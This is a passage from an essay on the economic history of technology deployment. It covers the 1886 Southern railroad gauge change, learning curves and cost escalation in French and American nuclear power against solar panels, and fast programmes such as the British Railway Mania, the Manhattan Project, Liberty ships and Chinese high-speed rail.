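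The Southern railroads could act together because they already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices. Its members discussed the gauge in July 1885, and in February 1886 they committed to a date for changing it. In the weeks before the change, they prepared the track and adjusted some of their locomotives and cars. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next two days, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run between the two networks.

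The share of Southern track compatible with the national network rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. It had hardly changed in the first half of the decade, so an S-curve fitted to those years would not have predicted the rise.

Cost doesn't seem to explain why the railroads waited to convert. One railroad spent about 1.6 times as much on conversion as the breaks in gauge had directly cost it in a year, so it could have recovered the money in less than two years. Still, the cartel may not have been essential to the conversion. Railroads in other regions had already given up their own gauges, and two major lines between the Midwest and the South converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on the rest to follow.

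Customers gained less than the speed of the conversion might suggest. Gross studied freight on 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern cities. On the shortest, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose about 50 percent and steamship traffic fell about 30 percent. The effect disappeared around 700 to 750 miles, because a fixed delay matters less on a long journey. But the cartel did not lower its prices, and by 1890 total shipments had not grown measurably faster on the routes where the new gauge helped most. Gross argues that the cartel helped the railroads convert and let them keep the savings.

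### Long waits and quick conversions

A single telephone exchange converted much as the Southern railroads did. The company spent years planning, installing equipment and handing out telephones. Then, usually at midnight on a Saturday, technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machine within minutes.

The Bell System as a whole took decades to convert because its exchanges didn't have to convert together. Catalina could keep its operators without much inconvenience to callers in Los Angeles, whereas a Southern railroad that kept the old gauge would have blocked its neighbours' trains. Making old and new equipment work together helps deployment start sooner but removes much of the pressure to finish. The steam hoists may have similarly made different gauges tolerable for longer.

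Container shipping, which began in 1956, involved more kinds of organisation than the change of gauge. Cranes replaced much of the dockworkers' labour, but as Feigenbaum and Gross note, this required massive investment in ships, containers, ports and skilled workers. A port gains little from a crane until ships bring containers it can lift, and shipping lines need the next port to be able to handle their containers. The companies therefore had to agree on container sizes, and they also had to reach agreements with the dockworkers. Neighbouring railroads mostly wanted the same thing from each other, but shipping lines, ports and dockworkers wanted different things, which makes a single changeover date for everyone much less likely.

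Sometimes one organisation can order most of the changes itself. When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it also introduced a new system for identifying taxpayers and moved work from local branches to central offices. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s depended more on other businesses, because besides new software and staff training, they needed suppliers to print the codes on their packaging.

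### Technologies that needed few other changes

Some important technologies spread quickly because their users had to change little else. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of hybrid corn, which farmers adopted quickly wherever it suited local conditions because it didn't require them to farm very differently. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century and greatly improved public health without significant changes in medical practice. Automation can be just as simple, as when a washing machine replaces washing clothes by hand and the rest of the household carries on as before.

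These examples agree with Bento and Wilson's tentative finding that technologies that could readily replace existing ones had shorter formative phases, though they are not a representative sample. They also show that a technology's importance is a poor guide to how slowly it will spread. Antibiotics were at least as important as the telephone dial, but doctors could prescribe them without the accompanying changes the dial required, such as new directories.

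## Learning by repetition in nuclear and solar power

Steam engines, tractors and the dial equipment for small telephone exchanges all spread slowly while they cost too much for most users. Producers often cut costs through practice, so a technology they build millions of times might become cheap sooner than one they build a few dozen times. The standard comparison is between nuclear and solar power, which both began generating electricity in the 1950s. Solar panels have since become far cheaper, while reactors in most countries have become more expensive.

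### The learning curve

Analysts usually describe the effect of practice with this formula:

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, and C(x) is the cost of a unit once producers have made x of them in total. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was before. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20 percent means that 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth about 51 and the thousandth about 11. The same percentage saving takes longer to achieve as production grows, because it requires four more units after the fourth and 500 more after the five-hundredth.

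The formula describes a correlation between cost and total production, which need not come from learning. Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper every year only because its materials do, while total production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 19 percent with each doubling, and an analyst would report a learning rate of 19 percent even though none of the decline came from learning.

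In studies of power stations, x is usually capacity in gigawatts. Ten gigawatts requires ten one-gigawatt reactors or about 33 million 300-watt solar panels. Going from the first unit to the last takes 3.3 doublings for the reactors and 25 for the panels. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the last reactor would cost 48 percent as much as the first reactor, and the last panel 0.4 percent as much as the first panel. A learning rate is unlikely to stay constant over 25 doublings, but the example shows how much more practice small units allow.

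A learning rate measured on capacity hides this difference. If units stay the same size, doubling the gigawatts also doubles the number of units, so reactors and panels can have the same learning rate. But going from 10 to 20 gigawatts gives reactor builders ten more attempts and panel makers 33 million. If units get larger, capacity also grows faster than the number of attempts. Builders who follow ten 500-megawatt reactors with five 1,000-megawatt ones have doubled their capacity but built only 50% more reactors.

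### France builds 58 reactors

After oil prices jumped in 1973, the French government committed the country to nuclear power. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, calls the result the most successful scale-up of a complex, capital-intensive energy technology in the recent history of industrialised countries. France built 58 reactors with a total capacity of 66 gigawatts, and connected 50 gigawatts of that to the grid between 1980 and 1990. The completed fleet supplied close to 80 percent of the country's electricity.

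Few organisations had to agree, because the government, the state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) and the state's nuclear research agency made the main decisions. A small elite of state engineers coordinated them. Safety rules stayed stable, and the public had little influence. EDF ordered reactors in standard series, based on a proven American design licensed from Westinghouse. It also employed thousands of engineers and managed construction itself instead of leaving this to a supplier. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, said it controlled the quality and cost of everything, even the steak in the site canteens.

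Grubler's figures for each series show how long the reactors took and what they cost:

| Series | Reactors | Years | Average construction (months) | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, 900 MW | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1, 900 MW | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2, 900 MW | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4, 1,300 MW | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4, 1,300 MW | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8,400 |
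| N4, 1,500 MW | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors. But costs rose as France gained experience. If we treat the series as built one after another, the total number of reactors built doubled about four times between the middle of the CP0 series and the middle of the P'4 series. Meanwhile, the cost per kilowatt rose by 71 percent, or about 14 percent with each doubling (a learning rate of about minus 14 percent).

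France therefore deployed reactors quickly without making them cheaper. It achieved this speed by building many at once, which limited how much builders could learn from one project before starting the next. If built in the average time, the first of the eighteen CP1 reactors would have joined the grid in about 1979, around the time work began on the last.

Grubler attributes the rising costs mainly to changes in design. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the research agency wanted technological leadership. The P'4 series departed from the tested Westinghouse design, and the N4 was an entirely new French one. He thinks safety improvements had little effect on costs. Some of the delay after 1981 was deliberate, because France had ordered more capacity than it needed and EDF stretched its construction schedules to keep its skilled workforce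 together.

### How much French costs rose

In his first full account of these costs, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler had to estimate each reactor's cost from EDF's yearly investment totals. In 2012 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published construction costs for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared the two sets of figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012). Costs rose by 3.76 percent a year in the auditors' figures and 8.97 percent in Grubler's. His estimates were quite accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones.

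Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience within a single type of reactor, even though each new type cost more. The evidence is fairly weak because size, experience and construction time all increased together in France, and an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. They found the learning effect only after combining these variables into fewer components.

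Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disputed the auditors' figures in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They wrote that the audit office left €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs out of its construction total of €73 billion, and reduced EDF's reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, partly addressed that objection by getting the engineering costs from EDF. In their data, costs rose about 4.5 percent a year, from about €920 per kilowatt for a pair of reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for a pair finished in 2000. That rate is much closer to the auditors' trend than to Grubler's. American costs rose almost fourteenfold between the cheapest reactor, finished in 1972, and the most expensive, finished in 1989.

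Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared the two countries and found that experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same model again. Reactors also took less time to build when fewer different models were under construction, which lowered costs indirectly. A country could therefore build dozens of reactors and still gain little of the experience that makes the next one cheaper.

### Whether reactors always become more expensive

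Most early research on reactor costs covered France and the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) added Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, for a total of 349 reactors, or 58 percent of all those ever built. It used the "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the reactor were finished in one night.

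They found much milder cost increases in many countries than in the United States, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Their best example was South Korea, where costs fell by half from the first reactor, begun in 1971. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation whose summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, points out that South Korea skipped the demonstration stage by importing large foreign reactors. A single utility also designs, builds, owns and operates the country's plants.

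Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the study's seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that the South Korean figures came from the nuclear utility without an independent audit. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues noted that the study gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places. They suspected that some were unfinished and that their reported costs were therefore estimates.

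Both groups also objected to leaving out interest, which Lovering and colleagues themselves put at an average of 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $6 billion however long it takes to build, and the utility spends that money evenly during construction and pays 8 percent interest. The utility owes about $7.3 billion at opening if construction takes five years, and about $9 billion if it takes ten.

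In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered that interest depends on each country's economy and financing arrangements, which can hide any trend in the cost of construction itself. They are right that overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders are learning. But a utility deciding whether to order a reactor has to pay the interest, so the critics' measure better explains how many reactors get built. South Korea remains an important counterexample, though it rests on unaudited figures.

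### Why American reactors became more expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, which means that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs with more than eight gigawatts of capacity, so mixing different designs did not explain the increase. For three of those four designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

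Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for the causes by dividing the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and comparing 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The reactor model was the same, but designs kept changing in response to new requirements, and crews had to redo work. In a survey at six plants, construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas, or waited for other crews.

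The researchers had enough data to follow one part, the steel and concrete containment building, to 2017. Its cost more than doubled from 1976. They attributed the increase to these causes:

- about 30 percent to research and development, chiefly changes in design;
- about 30 percent to safety work that interfered with construction, such as on-site inspections;
- most of the remaining 40 percent to falling productivity on site for other reasons, such as poor morale and missing materials.

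These shares are approximate, because safety was also one reason for the design changes. For example, a new cooling system let air circulate between the steel shell and the concrete, which required each layer to stand on its own and made the steel five times as thick. The containment building's direct costs were also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, so these shares may not apply to the rest of the plant.

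The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to build. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses data from Lovering and colleagues to report that these reactors had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long. But the industry was already in trouble. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident.

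### Reactors since 2005

After a long pause, utilities in Europe and the United States began building again, with new designs and few people who had built a reactor before:

| Project | Construction began | Planned opening | Actual opening | Early estimate | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2009 | 2023 | €3 billion | about €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2012 | connected to the grid in December 2024 | €3.3 billion | about €13 billion |
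| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013 | 2016–17 | 2023 and 2024 | $14 billion | about $35 billion |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | 2018 | 2025 | expected around 2030 | £18 billion | up to £35 billion |

The early estimates and later costs use different price years and treat interest differently, so they show only roughly how large each overrun was. The owners of another American project, VC Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it unfinished in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

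France connected 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the 1980s, but later took 17 years to connect a single reactor at Flamanville. It still had the same utility, EDF, and a centralised state, so neither guarantees speed. The difference was that EDF was now building only one reactor, to a new and larger design.

At Vogtle and VC Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. Both projects used prefabricated modules to reduce work on site, but workers still had to weld the modules together and connect pipes and cables. Extra quality checks and skill shortages may have cancelled out the savings.

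The US Department of Energy still expects repetition to lower costs. It estimates, in a passage quoted by Pielke, that a well-run first plant of an advanced design would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt and that the cost might fall to about $3,600 after 10 to 20 reactors. If costs follow the usual learning curve, that implies a learning rate of 12 to 15 percent. The forecasts that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected use rates of 1 to 10 percent, and no standard American design has had a positive rate.

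Large reactors don't have to be slow to build, though. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) found that China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates were building them more predictably and cheaply than other countries. The consultancy McKinsey reports that China, which builds standard designs, accounts for half of the reactors recently connected to the grid worldwide. Independent cost data for these reactors are scarce, but their construction times are easier to check. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990.

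### Solar power's slow start

Manufacturers sold solar cells in small markets for decades after Bell Laboratories made its first one in 1954. The cells powered satellites, where cost mattered little, and later remote telephone equipment, navigation buoys and pocket calculators. Together, these markets kept manufacturers in business while panels were far too expensive to compete with power stations.

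Solar power needed subsidies to reach larger markets. Japan began supporting rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed twenty years of high prices for solar electricity. Manufacturers could then expect enough sales to justify large factories. Chinese firms built most of these, and each expansion lowered the price and brought in more buyers.

By the end of 2025 the world had well over 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity, equal to nearly seven billion 300-watt panels, with roughly 500 gigawatts or more added that year. Panels sold for around 10 US cents a watt, compared with about $100 a watt in today's money in the mid-1970s. Estimates of the long-run learning rate, the fall in price with each doubling of cumulative production, are usually around 20 percent. Some of the fall came from cheaper materials and publicly funded research, and the learning curve can't separate their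 effects from those of practice.

Koomey and colleagues attribute the contrast with nuclear power to where the work happens. Nuclear companies tried to save money by building larger reactors, whereas solar companies saved money by making more panels in larger factories. Solar manufacturers can test a change on one production line and copy it to others within months. Lessons from building a reactor in Georgia may be of little use in Finland, where the design, regulator and workforce differ.

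However, comparing panels with reactors exaggerates the difference. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* argues that the cost of generating electricity matters more than learning rates. A solar farm also needs land, frames, wiring, labour and a grid connection. If panels cost 10 cents a watt and the whole farm costs 80 cents, even free panels would lower the total by only an eighth. Solar output also depends on daylight, so a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors.

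### Do small units explain speed?

Many people conclude from this history that technologies made of small, repeatable units spread faster than those made of large ones, and there are good reasons to expect this. A manufacturer can let many small units fail without being ruined, and a household can buy a few panels without financing from a group of banks. A solar farm can also sell electricity when it is half built, while a reactor earns nothing and accumulates interest on its debt until it is finished.

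But solar cells were just as small in 1960 as in 2020, so size can't explain why they spread slowly for the first half-century and quickly afterwards. Their price changed, and so did the demand that governments created. In Bento and Wilson's sample, too, unit size made no clear difference to how long the formative phase lasted. Their earlier report, *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (2014), concludes that governments can shorten this phase by promoting supply and demand at the same time.

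Using some of the largest machines ever built, France added nuclear power in the 1980s about twice as fast, relative to its population, as China added solar power in 2025. Each year, France added enough nuclear capacity to generate about 540 kilowatt-hours annually per person, judging by the output of the finished fleet. If solar panels produce 14 percent of their theoretical maximum, the roughly 300 gigawatts China installed in 2025 can generate about 260 kilowatt-hours annually per person, and the world's solar additions that year about 75. Small units may still matter more once a technology starts to spread widely, but France's record is hard to reconcile with that claim.

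The French result shows that large units can spread quickly, but not that they usually do, because France was the best nuclear case among industrialised countries and few others could copy its institutions. Solar power has grown quickly under many different governments, which suggests that small units make fast deployment less dependent on one capable buyer and a cooperative state.

Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate, so regulators inspect reactors much more closely than panels. American utilities cancelled reactors partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, whereas subsidies gave solar manufacturers reliable demand for years. Interest rates also affect reactors more because reactors take so long to build.

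How long an industry builds small units before enlarging them may matter as well as the units' size. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, found that industries typically built many small units before moving to large ones. Steam turbines in coal-fired power stations rarely exceeded 200 megawatts in their first fifty years. American reactors went from at most a couple of hundred megawatts to about 1,000 in roughly a decade. Wind turbines have also grown, from kilowatts to several megawatts, but research cited by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the cost of wind farms fell by more than 10 percent with each doubling of capacity. Costs may have fallen because factories still made the turbines in large numbers.

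Small modular reactors, which companies plan to make largely in factories, would be a better test, because they would face nuclear regulation but need less work on site. They would still offer far less repetition than solar panels. Ten gigawatts would take about 33 reactors of 300 megawatts each, so the number built would double only about five times after the first. At a learning rate of 10 percent, the top of the range in the forecasts, the thirty-third would cost about 40 percent less than the first. The first may also cost more per kilowatt than a large reactor, because a small plant spreads its fixed costs over less output.

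## When money or the state made deployment fast

The French state could order reactors by the dozen. Private investors have also paid for very fast construction. Between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852, they more than tripled the length of Britain's railways with almost no public money, and many lost heavily.

### The British Railway Mania

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could let it force landowners to sell. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how promoters got one. They published a prospectus and invited applications for shares. Successful applicants paid a 10 percent deposit and received scrip, a certificate that many of them sold on. By the end of November the promoters had to submit their plans, along with a contract in which named subscribers committed to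 provide three-quarters of the capital. Parliament then held hearings in a session that usually ended by August. Once a company had its Act, it asked shareholders for the rest of the money in instalments.

Landowners and rival companies could object at the hearings, but the procedure had a time limit. Promoters knew the result within about nine months, while SunZia's developers waited almost six years for their first federal approval.

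The boom began after a good harvest in 1843, when a few established lines were paying 10 percent a year and government bonds about 3 percent. These figures come from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, with the percentages worked out from his estimates of GDP:

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 |
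| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 |

According to Odlyzko, railways took half of all investment in Britain in 1847 and employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers. By the end of 1850, companies had 6,621 miles of railway open.

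In the five years to 1850, Britain's railway network grew from roughly an eighth of its eventual peak length to just under a third, or about four percentage points a year. Grübler's fitted curve, with a Δt of 57 years, rises by at most about two points a year. A diffusion time measured over many decades can fail to show a burst of construction like this one.

Railway companies built only part of what they had permission to build. Parliament authorised 9,768 miles from 1844 to 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852.

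### Why railway investors lost money

Railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The new lines cost more than promised and earned less. Many people blamed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko (2012) argues in *The Railway Mania* that false accounts only hid the problem for a while.

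He estimates that construction cost about 50 percent more than forecast and that revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower. Running the trains took about half of revenue, while promoters had expected 40 percent. These errors compounded. For example, a line that was expected to cost £100 and return 7 percent a year needed revenue of £11.67, of which £7 would be profit. With revenue 35 percent lower, it earned £7.58, and half of that, £3.79, was profit. Because the line had cost £150 to build, the return was about 2.5 percent, less than a government bond paid.

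The East Anglian Railway did worse than most. Its promoters forecast that it would cost £8,786 a mile and earn £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855, after several years of service, it was earning only £687 a mile.

Shareholders kept paying long after share prices began to fall. They had already spent so much that it seemed better to finish the lines and earn a little than to abandon them and get nothing. They still put in £13.1 million in 1850, when Parliament authorised only 8 miles of new railway. Sunk capital helped to finish the railway network, whereas it slowed the electrification of factories.

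Only a minority of the money came from novices. Campbell and Turner examined the lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants had pledged 31 percent of the capital, and clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, only 1.2 percent. The lists record who first signed up, not who held the shares when prices collapsed, so they don't show who lost the most. Still, they make it hard to blame the overbuilding on ignorance of business. An experienced merchant could judge one line sensibly and still not see that there would never be enough traffic for all of them.

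The investors left behind a large but inefficient network. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private benefits, public vices railways and logrolling in the nineteenth-century British Parliament*, found that vote trading between members accounted for nearly a quarter of the railway bills Parliament approved, and that it cost society between a third of a percent and 1 percent of GDP. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the process was wasteful, but thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because hardly anyone understood how the economy would grow. Private finance continued despite the losses. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, points out that a second boom in the 1860s added about as much mileage again.

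### Land and loans for an American railway

In 1862 the US Congress offered two private companies public help to build a railroad from the Missouri River to California. According to the National Park Service's *The Railroad Act of 1862*, each company received ten square miles of public land and a loan in government bonds for every mile of track it completed. The loan was $16,000 a mile on easy ground, $32,000 between the mountain ranges and $48,000 in the mountains, repayable with interest after thirty years.

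The companies broke ground in 1863 but laid little track. The Civil War offered investors better profits, and the army had priority for labour and materials, according to the National Park Service's *Golden Spike*. In 1864 Congress doubled the land grant. It also let each company borrow as much from private lenders as it borrowed from the government, and gave the private lenders first claim on the railway if the company failed.

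That change moved most of the risk to the government. For each mile of mountain track, the company could now borrow $48,000 from the government and another $48,000 from private lenders. If it went bankrupt and the line sold for $60,000 a mile, the private lenders would recover all their money and the government only $12,000. Under the 1862 terms, the government would have been repaid first.

Even on these terms, construction picked up only when the end of the war freed workers and supplies. The companies finished the nearly 1,800-mile line by May 1869.

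The companies that built the first U.S. transcontinental railroad may not have needed the government's subsidies. *The First U.S. Transcontinental Railroad* (Duran 2013) used reports from the time and a simulation to estimate what investors expected, and found that they expected the railroad to be profitable. Northern and Southern members of Congress had long fought over the railroad, until secession removed the Southern members. In Duran's view, the subsidies encouraged investment by reducing political risk. If he is right, the government's commitment to the railroad mattered at least as much as the value of the land and bonds it provided.

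The loans were expensive to collect. In 1894 Marion Cannon, a congressman from California, told a House committee that the companies owed about $178 million in principal and interest.

### Building before the science was settled

When the US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, nobody knew how to make enough material for a bomb. Uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is less than 1 percent of natural uranium and chemically almost identical to the rest. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how the Army pursued three ways of separating it in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Army also built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb instead of uranium-235. Construction of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was well under way before chemists had a usable barrier to filter the gas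 through.

By the end of 1945 the diffusion plant had cost $512 million, an electromagnetic plant $478 million and a small thermal plant $16 million, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. A simple calculation shows why a builder would pay for all three. If each method has an even chance of working and takes two years to try, building all three at once gives an 87.5 percent chance of success within two years. Trying them one at a time gives the same chance and costs less, because the builder can stop at the first success and pays for an average of 1.75 plants instead of three, but it may take six years. Building all three at once therefore costs about 70 percent more on average and can save four years.

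No enrichment method was working well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to the next. The Army shut the thermal plant soon after the war and most of the electromagnetic one by the end of 1946.

The project also moved fast because the government used powers that no private company had. The Army took the land under a 1942 war powers act, and some residents had 30 days to leave. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver for its magnet windings.

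Research took up little of the Manhattan Project's budget. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent of spending, while the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for about 80 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

### Aircraft and Liberty ships

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for enough factories to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American manufacturers delivered about 6,000 military aircraft that year, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944.

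American aircraft makers already had designs and factories to build on. The B-17 bomber had first flown in 1935 and the B-24 in 1939, and French and British orders had paid for larger factories. The government financed most of the new plants and in February 1942 stopped civilian car production, which freed the car makers' workers, machine tools and suppliers. Conversion was still slow in places. Ford began building a huge bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941. The plant produced only a few dozen B-24s in 1942 and did not reach its target of roughly one an hour until 1944, partly because the Air Forces kept changing the design and partly because Ford had to find and train tens of thousands of workers.

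The government chose one simple design for cargo ships and kept it. The Liberty ship was based on a British freighter and used an old type of steam engine because the navy needed the available turbines. Eighteen shipyards, many of them new, built 2,710 of these ships between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 the average was around 40 days, and one yard launched a ship in under five days as a publicity stunt.

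The early ships took more than a million hours of labour each, and later ones roughly half that. Yard records imply that labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled its total output. The economist Peter Thompson later showed that the yards had also installed far more equipment during the war than earlier researchers had realised, and that this accounts for a large part of the apparent gain from practice. Haste also affected quality. Yards saved time by welding the hulls instead of riveting them, and some hulls cracked at sea.

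Liberty ships were more like nuclear reactors than solar panels in that they were large and assembled outdoors by thousands of people. But the shipyards built the same design over and over, which American reactor builders never managed to do.

### Apollo and China's high-speed railways

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The United States already had a missile industry, and engineers had been developing the engine later used in the Moon rocket's first stage since the late 1950s. Haste did harm here too, contributing to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. More than a year and a half passed before the next crewed flight.

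China's high-speed railways are the largest recent example. The government adopted a national plan in 2004 and ordered trains from Japanese and European companies on condition that they teach Chinese manufacturers to build them. Japan had been running high-speed trains for forty years by then. China's first 350 km/h line opened between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008. Later that year the government began a large stimulus programme in response to the financial crisis and brought forward the construction of many lines. By the end of 2020 the country had about 38,000 km of high-speed line, far more than the rest of the world combined.

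In China, a single state railway system ordered the lines, builders used standard designs with prefabricated viaduct sections, and landowners had little power to object. As in Britain, much of the network may never pay for itself, but the losses fall on a heavily indebted state-owned company rather than on private shareholders. In July 2011, a collision between two trains near Wenzhou killed 40 people. The government then lowered train speeds and temporarily suspended approvals of new lines.

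### What the fast programmes had in common

The costs of the loans, aircraft and ships in this table are rough estimates:

| Programme | Years | Cost relative to national output | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Railway Mania | 1844–52 | 7.3% in 1847 | 2,000 miles of working railway |
| US transcontinental railway | 1862–69 | Federal loans worth about 0.7% of one year's output | Railways across the eastern states |
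| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | About 0.4% in peak years | Laboratory evidence of fission; large chemical and engineering firms |
| US military aircraft | 1940–45 | About 4% over the period | Tested designs; aircraft and car factories |
| Liberty ships | 1941–45 | Under 1% over the period | A British design and a familiar engine |
| Apollo | 1961–69 | About 0.4% in peak years | Missiles and a large engine in development |
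| Chinese high-speed rail | 2004 onwards | About 1.2% in 2015, for all railways | Japanese and European trains |

Every programme could use existing skills and firms. Even the Manhattan Project, which had the least proven technology, could hand construction to companies such as DuPont that had already built large chemical works. All the programmes also tolerated waste, such as duplicate railways, redundant uranium plants and cracked ships.

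The other conditions varied more. Fast construction doesn't require a single buyer. One directed each of the state programmes, but the Railway Mania had thousands of investors and hundreds of competing companies. Suspending procedures helped in wartime, but the British railways went through full hearings with a deadline. Priority access to labour and materials seems harder to do without. War planners got it by decree, and British railway companies got it by outbidding everyone else, which many people said helped cause the financial panic of 1847. The transcontinental companies had generous loans but no priority, and they waited for the army to finish.

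These programmes all got built, so they don't show how often a government that spends freely will succeed. American energy research after the 1973 oil shock is a useful comparison because observers generally judge it less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as Stine (2009) noted in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 2008 dollars, the energy programmes cost slightly under $3.4 billion a year, compared with $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo, according to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. They never took more than 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of what the other two took in their peak years. But too little money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since their annual budget was still more than three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's. Energy researchers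 also had to produce things that millions of households and firms would choose to buy.

### The dispute over fast energy transitions

*How long will it take?* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten national energy transitions that took between 1 and 16 years, including nuclear power in France, natural gas in the Netherlands, air conditioning in the United States, bottled cooking gas in Indonesia and Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol. Sovacool used these cases to challenge the common view that energy transitions take decades or centuries.

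Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that Sovacool's comparison was inconsistent. He measured the time a technology took to reach 25 percent of its market, while the historical studies he compared his results with usually measured the time to 50 percent. Grubler and his coauthors say his times should therefore be doubled.

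On their own assumptions, doubling the time to reach 25 percent overestimates the time to reach 50 percent. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100 percent, with growth rate k, going from 1 to 25 percent takes 3.5/k years and going from 1 to 50 percent takes 4.6/k, which is 31 percent longer. Sovacool's slowest case, which took 16 years to reach 25 percent, would therefore reach 50 percent in 21 years rather than 32. Doubling would be about right if growth were linear, as Kramer and Haigh found it to be for new energy sources once they had reached about 1 percent of world supply.

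Their objection to the Brazilian case is stronger. Flex-fuel cars made up 90 percent of new car sales in 2009 but only 40 percent of registered cars in 2010. The ethanol they burned supplied 18 percent of the energy used in road transport. Even if new sales change within a year, the cars already on the road take much longer to wear out.

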